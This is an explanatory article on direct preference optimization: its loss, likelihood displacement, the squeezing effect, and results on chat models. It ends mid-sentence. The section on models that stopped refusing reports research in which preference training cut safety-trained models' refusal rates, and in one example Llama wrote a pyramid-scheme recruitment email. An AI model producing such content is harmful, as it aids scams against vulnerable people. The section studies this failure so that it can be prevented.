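# Which outputs direct preference optimization can change, and why: text, diffusion images, image tokens and speech

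## What DPO changes and how the change is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generative model on comparisons between outputs. Each training example contains a prompt and two outputs, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss computed from a fixed dataset of comparisons.

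Practitioners took some months to adopt DPO. According to Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they first had to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Language models including Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct then used DPO or a variant of it. Newer models such as Olmo 3 (November 2025) still use it, although Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, a more recent course on the subject, regards it as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

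The DPO loss can be applied to any generative model, not only a text model, if the probability of an output can be computed or usefully estimated. Rafailov and colleagues listed other kinds of generative model among the possible applications, and researchers have since tried DPO on images and speech, with uneven results. DPO has markedly changed chat replies and diffusion images, but published findings conflict for one family of models that builds images from discrete tokens. Comparing these cases requires knowing what the loss rewards and which of several quantities each study measured.

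### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The prompt is usually written x, the preferred output ("winner") y_w and the rejected output ("loser") y_l. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes on-policy pairs, which the model being trained generated itself, from off-policy pairs, which come from an existing dataset. The original recipe is on-policy: sample two answers from the starting model and ask people which is better. In practice, Rafailov and colleagues often reused public data. For their dialogue experiment, they took 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies from an unknown language model, and first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred replies so that it would already produce similar text. The preference labels can also come from a strong language model, as Lambert says they do for most modern DPO data.

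To turn comparisons into a training signal, DPO borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It supposes that every output has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

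When two outputs have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that output is preferred with a probability of about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2.2, about 90 percent. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

### From a reward objective to the loss

RLHF looks for a model π that earns high reward without straying far from where it began. The starting point is the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model before preference training. Distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The objective is

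$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts, where the constant β sets the price of moving away. Both terms are averages over the model's own outputs, so they combine into one expression, which equals −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z(x), with

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

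A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the best possible model. π\* multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the output's reward, and Z(x) rescales these probabilities to sum to one. Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible output, so the formula cannot be used directly.

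Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is therefore the same for both outputs of a pair, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward of an output, and the difference between the two log-ratios, before multiplication by β, is the margin:

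$$m = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here ρ(y) is the log-ratio of an output y, and π_θ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ. The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms: a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by e, about 2.72. DPO chooses the parameters that make the observed judgements most probable, which means minimising

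$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

averaged over all pairs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the reference terms, the loss could reward an output for having been likely before training. With these terms, a low loss means that the model has changed in the right direction, but it may still rank the pair incorrectly. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected output 40 nats more log-probability than the preferred one. At β = 0.1, shifting this difference by 22.5 nats toward the preferred output is enough to bring the loss for that pair down to 0.1, yet the trained model still gives the rejected output 17.5 nats more log-probability.

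The derivation shows that a large β keeps the model close to the reference, while a small one leaves it free to move. For the same gap in reward, a smaller β requires a larger difference in log-ratios, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains. Lambert adds that β and the dataset together determine how far a DPO model ends up from its reference, because the loss leads directly to the optimal solution. This is true of the ideal solution but less so of real runs, where the stopping point also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Most datasets record one judgment per pair, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* also points out that when the judgments are unanimous, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

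### The starting value and the gradient

Before the first update, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is log 1 = 0, every margin is 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log ½ = ln 2, about 0.693. This starting loss is the same for any data, including pairs with random labels and pairs in which one output is plainly better. A run that ends near 0.693 has, on average, failed to separate its pairs, though some margins may be positive and others negative. The final loss alone does not show whether the pairs contained nothing to learn or the training was too short or its updates too small.

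The gradient shows how the parameters leave this point:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta m)\;\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each gradient-descent step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred output and against the direction that raises that of the rejected one. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes no gradient and affects the update only through the weight σ(−βm), which lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. The weight starts at ½ for every pair. At β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.1 once the margin m reaches 22.5 nats, so pairs that the model has already separated contribute less and less to training.

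In the first update, DPO gives every pair a weight of ½, regardless of how much better the preferred output is. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points this out in a study whose pairs were scored with a grading rubric. When the study raised the minimum score gap between the two outputs in a pair from one point to five, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, and the win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 percent. Because the filter changed both the gap and the amount of data, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either.

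The weight does matter later in training. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, an older method that also raises the probability of preferred outputs and lowers that of rejected ones, but without the weight. On a summarisation task, the model trained with unlikelihood repeated one word over and over.

### How a model assigns a probability to an output

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate a sequence one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, so its logarithm is a sum over positions. *From r to Q* (2024) writes the margin in the DPO loss as the sum of the per-token log-ratios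 of the preferred output minus the corresponding sum for the rejected one. The DPO loss does not divide these sums by length, but some variants do. SimPO, for example, uses the average log-probability per token and also drops the reference model.

A text tokenizer cuts a string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Its designers build the vocabulary by counting which character sequences recur in a large body of text. Common words usually get their own token, while the tokenizer splits rare words, names and long numbers into several. Joining the tokens restores the original text. Changing a single token can reverse the meaning of an answer, as when "no" replaces "yes".

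An autoregressive model can generate images only if they are represented as tokens. A neural network called the encoder converts the picture into a grid of vectors. The system then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, and keeps only that entry's number. This process is called vector quantization, and the numbers are VQ tokens. A second network, the decoder, turns them back into pixels, with some loss of detail. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) reports that in Janus-Pro, a model that both describes and generates images, the grid has 24 × 24 = 576 positions and the codebook has 16,384 entries. One token therefore holds at most 14 bits, and the whole picture about one kilobyte. *Janus-Pro-R1* (2025), which builds on the same model, describes generation as predicting 576 visual tokens in sequence. The log-probability of an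 image is then a sum of 576 terms, and DPO applies with its formula unchanged. A visual token has no fixed meaning comparable to that of a word; its effect on the picture depends on how the decoder combines it with the tokens around it.

A diffusion model is trained on real images with random noise added, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming, and learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. It produces no sequence of tokens whose probabilities could be multiplied. The same image can arise through countless paths of partly denoised images, and an exact probability would have to account for all of them. Training therefore uses a bound on the likelihood or a weighted prediction error, and DPO for diffusion models replaces the log-probability with a quantity of this kind.

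### Four senses in which an output can move

Reports that DPO "worked" or "failed" on some kind of output can refer to any of four measurements.

The loss depends directly only on the margin, which can grow even as the preferred output becomes less likely. If the preferred output loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 32.5, the margin is 22.5, and the loss falls by the same amount as if the first had gained 10 nats and the second had lost 12.5. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a single small update lowers the probability of the preferred output when the two log-likelihood gradients overlap so strongly that their inner product exceeds the squared length of the preferred output's own gradient. This common effect is called likelihood displacement. Lambert shows it in a training run of the one-billion-parameter model Olmo, where the margin widens while the log-probability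 of the preferred answers drifts down.

Whether the preferred output itself became more likely is therefore a separate measurement, and it can be the more useful one. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained a customer-service agent with 16 DPO configurations. The agent's results improved under the configurations that kept the implicit reward of the preferred actions positive, meaning those actions had become more likely than under the reference model. Where that reward turned negative, the agent lost earlier abilities, even though the margins were larger. The finding rests on one nine-billion-parameter model and 161 preference pairs from the same benchmark as the test, so it is better evidence that the two measurements can disagree than that one of them predicts success in general.

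A gain for the preferred output can still leave the model's behaviour as it was. Any particular paragraph is an extremely improbable event. If its log-probability rises from −60 to −50 nats, it has become about 22,000 times likelier, and nobody who samples from the model will ever see it. A change in behaviour requires a shift in the distribution as a whole, which KL divergence captures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

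The average covers outputs that the trained model generates, not the training pairs. For text, Rafailov and colleagues sum the divergences at each token to get the sequence's divergence. Some studies instead estimate the divergence on a fixed set of outputs, as Rao and Rachuri do with their preference dataset. Such an estimate can differ from the divergence on new samples from the trained model.

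KL divergence does not measure quality. It rises when a model learns to open every reply with the same pleasantry, just as it rose for the model that repeated one word. Human or automated judges must assess whether samples have improved, and their verdicts depend on the procedure. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Human raters chose the DPO summary 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47 percent of the time when the instructions asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54 percent when they also asked for concision, so the wording changed which model won. With the second wording, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements in 67 percent of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (65 percent). By this measure GPT-4 was no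 worse a judge than a second person, but neither is precise.

### Spreading a margin over many positions

The length of an output affects how these measurements relate. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, lowering the loss for one pair from 0.693 to 0.1 requires a margin of about 22.5 nats, since −log σ(0.1·m) = 0.1 gives 0.1·m ≈ 2.25. With β = 0.5, which they used for summarisation, 4.5 nats is enough. The required margin is the same for a short answer and a large picture because the loss contains only the sum over positions. Divided evenly, the change per position is therefore much smaller in the longer output. The last column of the table assumes that the preferred and rejected outputs have equal length and that the log-probability of one rises as much as that of the other falls.

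| Output | Positions | Margin per position | Rise in probability of each preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text answer | 56 | 0.40 nats | 22% |
| Janus-Pro image | 576 | 0.039 nats | 2% |
| Image of 64 × 64 tokens, as in the model Emu3 | 4,096 | 0.0055 nats | 0.3% |

Raising a token's probability from 10 percent to 12.2 percent makes it appear noticeably more often, while raising it from 10 percent to 10.03 percent makes no noticeable difference at that position alone. The loss on a long output can therefore fall a lot through changes that are each almost imperceptible.

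This arithmetic shows how thinly training can spread a change, but it does not prove that DPO cannot change long outputs. The margin need not be divided evenly, and a few positions, perhaps those that determine a picture's composition, could account for most of it. Small shifts can also accumulate. Each token that an autoregressive model samples becomes part of the context for the next, so a slight but consistent shift early in the sequence can lead to a different continuation. Training can also continue past a loss of 0.1. How much a margin of 22.5 nats changes what people see or hear depends on which tokens account for it and how those tokens affect the finished output.

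## One-word answers and refusals: where the probability goes

A one-word answer is the simplest output that DPO can train. The whole margin comes from one position rather than hundreds, and a shift of a few nats is enough to replace one word with another. Razin and colleagues trained three language models on such answers and found that the probability often went to a third word instead of the preferred one, sometimes a word with the opposite meaning.

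### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues used the 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means from Persona, a dataset of statements that express some character trait. Each prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the model replies with a single token. They first fine-tuned each model for one pass over these prompts. For statements that expressed the trait, they chose the target answer at random from No, Never, Maybe and Perhaps. For the others, they chose from words such as Yes and Sure. They then ran 100 DPO steps with β = 0.1 on a single prompt and one pair of answers, for example No preferred over Never. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair and discarded every run in which the loss rose at some step, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

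| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none notable |
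| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. When the models learned to prefer Yes over No, the probability went mostly to other forms of "yes". The catastrophic cases arose when the preferred and rejected answers were close in meaning.

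Each of these falls is the largest drop between any two training steps, averaged over the runs, rather than the change from start to finish. In the Gemma runs with No over Never, the probability of No was about 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start, despite the fall. In the OLMo runs with the same pair, Yes gained 0.40 on average within five steps and was among the three tokens that gained most in all eight stable runs. By step 25, however, the largest gain was for " no", in lower case with a space before it, which was up by 0.90. The tokenizer has separate entries for "No", " No" and " no", although a reader would take them for the same answer. Much of the measured displacement was therefore probability moving from one spelling of a word to another.

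The brief rise of Yes still matters because ordinary training uses each pair once or a few times, not a hundred times in a row, and may well stop while the wrong word is gaining probability.

The experiment also shows that displacement can occur without the causes earlier papers had proposed, which were limited model capacity, interference between many training examples or tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. The effect appeared in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers. It also appeared without the initial fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B runs of this kind, with "Sure" preferred over "Yes", the probability of "certain" had risen by 0.93 by step 25, but by step 100 the probability had shifted back to "Sure". IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, gave similar results, though the falls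 in probability were small in some models.

### How a third word gains

The explanation lies in the last layer of the model. After reading the prompt, the network has condensed it into a hidden state h, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z of the same length. The inner product of the two gives the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

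$$\log \pi(z\mid x) = W_z\cdot h - \log\sum_{z'} e^{W_{z'}\cdot h}$$

DPO raises the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred token y⁺ and the rejected token y⁻. The last term is the same for both tokens and drops out of the difference, which leaves (W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻})·h. The quickest way to increase this by changing h is to move h in the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}. If s is the size of the step, the logit of any token z then changes by

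$$\Delta_z = s\; W_z\cdot\big(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big)$$

This holds for every token in the vocabulary, including those that appear in no training pair. Tokens whose output vectors point in the direction of the difference gain probability, regardless of their meaning.

In a toy vocabulary of three words, No, Never and Yes have output vectors (−1, 1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1). A fixed bias added to each logit sets their starting probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Training changes only the hidden state h. No is preferred over Never, so h moves along (−1, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0). A step of size s in that direction lowers the logit of No by s and that of Never by 2s, and raises that of Yes by s.

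| Token | Start | s = 0.1 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 79.0% | 50.8% | 12.8% |
| Never | 10% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Yes | 10% | 12.1% | 46.9% | 87.0% |

No and Never both lie to the left in this picture, with Never further out. The direction from Never to No therefore points right, away from both and toward Yes. The margin grows by exactly s, which lowers the loss as intended, but the model ends up answering Yes. At s = 2 the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.60, so the gradient would keep moving the model in the same direction.

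Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for models in which both the hidden states and the output vectors are free to change. The preferred token does worse the larger the inner product of its output vector with that of the rejected token, and the more the other likely tokens align with the difference between the two. Training the output vectors works in the opposite direction. It adds a term to the growth rate of log π(y⁺) that is never negative:

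$$\big(1-\pi(y^+\mid x)+\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)\,\lVert h\rVert^2$$

In the toy case this term is 0.3‖h‖², and the movement of the hidden state contributes −0.1. If ‖h‖² exceeded one third and both parts learned at the same rate, No would gain overall. The geometry allows displacement, but whether it occurs depends on the sizes of these terms in a particular model.

Measurements on the three models fit the account of where the probability goes. The difference W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻} has one part along the preferred token's vector and another at right angles to it. Output vectors are known to encode meaning, so a large right-angle part can favour words unrelated to the preferred one. The right-angle part was larger for every pair tested. For No over Never in Gemma-2B, it measured 3.14, and the part along the preferred token's vector measured 0.16. But Gemma-2B also had the smallest falls in the preferred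 token's probability, so the ratio between the two parts does not predict how severe the displacement will be.

Other training pairs can further lower the preferred answer's probability, for example when they reject the same word for a different prompt. According to the theory of Razin and colleagues, this can happen even when the pairs don't conflict. Training the model to prefer "Sure" over "Maybe" on one prompt can raise the probability of "Sure" on a second prompt with a similar hidden state, and so lower the probability of the answer preferred there.

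### Longer answers and the CHES score

In a multi-token answer, the model computes a new hidden state at each position but uses the same output vectors throughout. When DPO lowers the probability of a token in the rejected answer, it shifts the output vectors along the hidden state at that position. This also changes the probabilities at every other position with a similar hidden state, including positions in the preferred answer. If the two answers have similar hidden states, much of the decrease intended for the rejected answer also applies to the preferred one.

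Razin and colleagues condense this into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and S⁻ the corresponding sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S^+\cdot S^- \;-\; \lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

The first term estimates how much of the push against the rejected answer reaches the preferred one, and the second estimates how strongly the push for the preferred answer reinforces itself. The score compares the two terms as the gradient condition in *Stable Preference Optimization* does, but uses sums of hidden states instead of gradients. The exact theory multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. About 69 percent of these coefficients were positive on average, and the score sets them all to one. This is a crude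 simplification, but it makes the score computable in a single pass of the model over the dataset.

To test it, the researchers ranked the pairs in the chat preference dataset UltraFeedback by score and took subsets of 512 pairs around the lowest, 25th, 50th, 75th and highest percentiles. They trained a separate copy of each model on each subset. The log-probability of the preferred answers rose on subsets with low scores and fell on subsets with high scores, and a higher score always went with a less favorable change. Because all subsets were the same size, the amount of training cannot explain this ordering. Two simpler measures of similarity did not identify the harmful pairs. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the other was the inner product of the two final hidden states.

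The score depends strongly on answer length. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products (over 99 percent of them in Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so longer answers have larger sums. Suppose every hidden state were the same unit vector. A preferred answer of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20 would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100, and with the lengths exchanged the score would be 20 × 10 − 20² = −200. In UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest scores tended to have the longer answer on the rejected side. Razin and colleagues therefore select data with a version that divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the preferred answer's length. Both pairs in the example would then score zero.

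CHES predicts how far the preferred answer's probability will fall, but not which answers will become more probable instead. For long texts, the theory gives no simple rule for that either. Testing whether displacement does harm requires outputs that can be clearly sorted into good and bad.

### Models that stopped refusing

Refusals of dangerous requests are such outputs. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models already trained for safety, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They used 435 of the 450 unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

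After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The pass took only about twelve updates, with about 370 training prompts in batches of 32.

Much of this comes from the training data. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts, the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals. When asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama gave two refusals that differed in little more than their opening words, and both ended by offering other help. After training, it wrote the email. Such a pair trains the model against one refusal and towards another that is almost the same, as with "No" and "Never". The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by an average of 59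 nats in Gemma and 48 in Llama.

The refusal rate fell whether the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two compliant answers. The reward model's choices did not cause the drop, since breaking the ties at random led to similar results.

The researchers compared three remedies:

- Filtering: they kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. These were mostly pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer.
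- A supervised term: they kept all the pairs and added a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer.
- New data: they replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones from SORRY-Bench, in which a refusal by one of various models always stood against a compliant answer.

All three prevented the drop, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. The log-probabilities tell a different story:

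| Training | Gemma-2B-IT, change for preferred answers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, change for preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 nats | −48.1 nats |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 nats | −27.7 nats |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 nats | +28.6 nats |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 nats | +24.9 nats |

Filtering gave better behaviour than the supervised term, even though it left most of the displacement in place. This is probably because the displaced probability now went to other refusals. A model can refuse in many ways, so it hardly matters if one wording becomes rarer. The supervised term did make the preferred wordings more likely, but training with it still used all the near-identical pairs.

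The filtering result is weakened because the filtered runs differed from the others in the amount of training as well as the kind of pairs. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than a single batch, and none of the comparisons used a random subset of the same size. Too little training could explain why the refusal rate did not fall, but not why it rose. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about equally well, but refusals dropped again with larger shares.

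The learning rate may also have contributed to the size of the drop. For the full dataset, the researchers chose the largest of five learning rates that still left the training loss below its starting value. Razin and colleagues do not suggest that DPO generally has such effects, and they point to the many chat models it has improved. The experiment shows that training a model only to refuse can make it refuse less, even when the loss falls and every label is correct.

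### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give another account of the lost probability. Theirs starts from the softmax function and does not involve the meaning of words. Suppose that training does nothing but lower the probability of one rejected token, and that only the output vectors change. With p_i for the current probability of token i and η for the effective step size, the logits change by

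$$\Delta_i = \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq y^-), \qquad \Delta_{y^-} = -\eta\,(1-p_{y^-})$$

The logit of every other token rises in proportion to the token's current probability. In the three-word example, pushing down Never with η = 1 raises the logit of No by 0.8 and the logit of Yes by 0.1. After the softmax, No has risen from 80 to 92 percent, while Yes has fallen from 10 to 6 percent even though it was not the rejected token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the most likely of the other tokens always gains probability. The rest tend to lose it, especially when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the rejected token was already improbable.

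The last condition makes off-policy data a particular risk. If people or another model wrote the answers, both may be improbable under the model being trained. Pushing down the rejected answer then lowers the probability of nearly everything else, including the preferred answer, and raises the probability of whatever the model was already most likely to write.

To look for this in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two chat datasets. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers and of many other texts, such as paraphrases, answers to other questions and random strings of words. During DPO, all of these eventually fell. To find what had gained probability, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The summed log-probability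 of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, ordinary supervised training raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90.

The measurement shows that the models became far more certain of their next token. The theory predicts that the probability goes to the tokens that were most likely at the start, but the measurement does not show this, because the top token may differ from one check to the next. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing certainty may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

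Their remedy, which follows from the theory, was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when DPO began lowering their probability. Before DPO, this model won about 47 percent of comparisons with one prepared in the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude 3. After six epochs, it won 67 and 54 percent.

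### Where the two accounts part

In both accounts, pushing down the rejected output causes the loss of probability, and the lost probability goes to outputs outside the pair. The accounts differ on which outputs gain it. In the three-word example, the geometry of the output vectors pushes probability from No to Yes, while squeezing pushes it the other way.

The difference comes from what each analysis holds fixed. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state cannot change, DPO on a single pair of one-token answers never lowers the preferred token's probability. The upward push on No and the downward push on Never then leave the logit of Yes unchanged, so the squeeze disappears. They conclude that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation, because displacement did occur with such pairs in their experiment. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when both tokens follow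 the same text, but reply that squeezing still dominates when the preceding texts are dissimilar. In longer answers, the preceding texts differ after the first differing word, so a push against the rejected answer is not necessarily cancelled by a matching push for the preferred one. The output-vector mechanism is therefore the better explanation for one-word answers, and squeezing becomes plausible as answers grow longer and less alike.

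Razin and colleagues also warn about different data than Ren and Sutherland do: pairs that are too similar, rather than rejected answers that are too improbable. The refusal experiment supports the similarity explanation, because displacement was severe with on-policy answers and absent with human-labelled answers, which came from other models. However, training on the human-labelled pairs used a learning rate five times lower, so the difference may not be due to the data alone. Squeezing may also have contributed. If the rejected token is the most likely one, the second most likely token gains probability, and in a model that refuses three times out of four, the most likely alternative to a refusal may well be compliance.

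Later work has mostly developed the squeezing account. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found the same pattern in Pythia-410M. Preferred and rejected answers both became less probable, probability gathered on outputs the model was already confident in, and outputs that were already improbable declined most. Ren and Sutherland had used the same model and dataset, so this confirms their observation without extending it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that answer questions about images. It attributes the squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already tell are bad. DPO's weight should shrink enough to make such pairs harmless, but the paper reports that it often does not, and the rejected answer's share of the gradient stays too large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the theory to other methods that push probabilities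 down, including machine unlearning and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled outputs for the same prompt.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing mathematically to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the push against rejected answers makes prediction errors grow fast. It recommends an optimiser that accounts for this curvature. The paper uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, which blurs a useful distinction between an observed effect and one proposed cause of it.

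The case for similarity has had less follow-up. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews it and concludes that similar pairs might contribute more than others, but notes that different studies measured similarity in different ways. The measure matters a great deal, since edit distance failed on the chat data where CHES succeeded.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement as a tendency of both probabilities to go to zero and works out which alternatives to the KL penalty in the loss would prevent it. The supervised term in the refusal experiment is a simpler fix to the loss. Deciding between the two explanations would still require an experiment that varies the similarity of the answers and the probability of the rejected one independently, keeps the learning rate fixed, and records which outputs gain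 probability.

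## Chat replies: better answers from a model that rarely reverses its rankings

A request for advice or an explanation has many acceptable replies, and users rarely care which one they get. This makes chat an easier case for DPO than one-word answers. The model can improve even if the preferred wording loses probability, as long as other good wordings gain it. Much of the evidence that DPO works comes from such free-form text, although the improved models still rank many preference pairs wrongly.

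### Gains on chat benchmarks

In the first results, from 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that human raters preferred DPO's summaries to a PPO model's. More recent studies usually compare a model before and after DPO on a fixed set of questions. For *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with versions of Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and trained them for one pass over UltraFeedback. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. DPO raised Llama's score from 5.64 to 6.51 and Qwen's from 5.88 to 6.88.

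*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) found a larger change in one fault. It tests whether a model giving advice puts warmth ahead of what the user is trying to achieve, which it calls goal displacement (unrelated to likelihood displacement). On one family of test prompts, OLMo-2 7B showed the fault in 52.3 percent of cases both before and after supervised fine-tuning, and in 13.8 percent after DPO. Failures to complete the task declined mostly during supervised fine-tuning. Each training stage has its own data, so the comparison does not show whether the DPO loss or the preference data removed the fault.

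Such gains also depend on the starting model and the length of training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* applied DPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already a finished chat model, using pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model's summaries beat the starting model's 51.8 percent of the time after one epoch, 45.0 percent after two and 34.7 percent after four.

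### Preferred replies lose probability on new data too

Likelihood displacement also occurs in the chat models that improve. Yang and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both the preferred and the rejected replies in UltraFeedback's held-out test set. They attribute this mainly to the similarity of the two replies. In one UltraFeedback pair, both replies are "Female." The gradients of such a pair cancel exactly, so training on it doesn't change the model. In another, the replies are two nearly identical sentences about someone taking a coke out of a cooler.

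Their remedy, DPO-Shift, multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected reply by a factor f between 0 and 1. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected replies, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - f\,r_l\big)$$

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two replies' log-probabilities. An ordinary DPO update moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, while DPO-Shift moves them along g_w − f g_l. Up to positive factors, one small step of DPO-Shift therefore changes two quantities relative to DPO:

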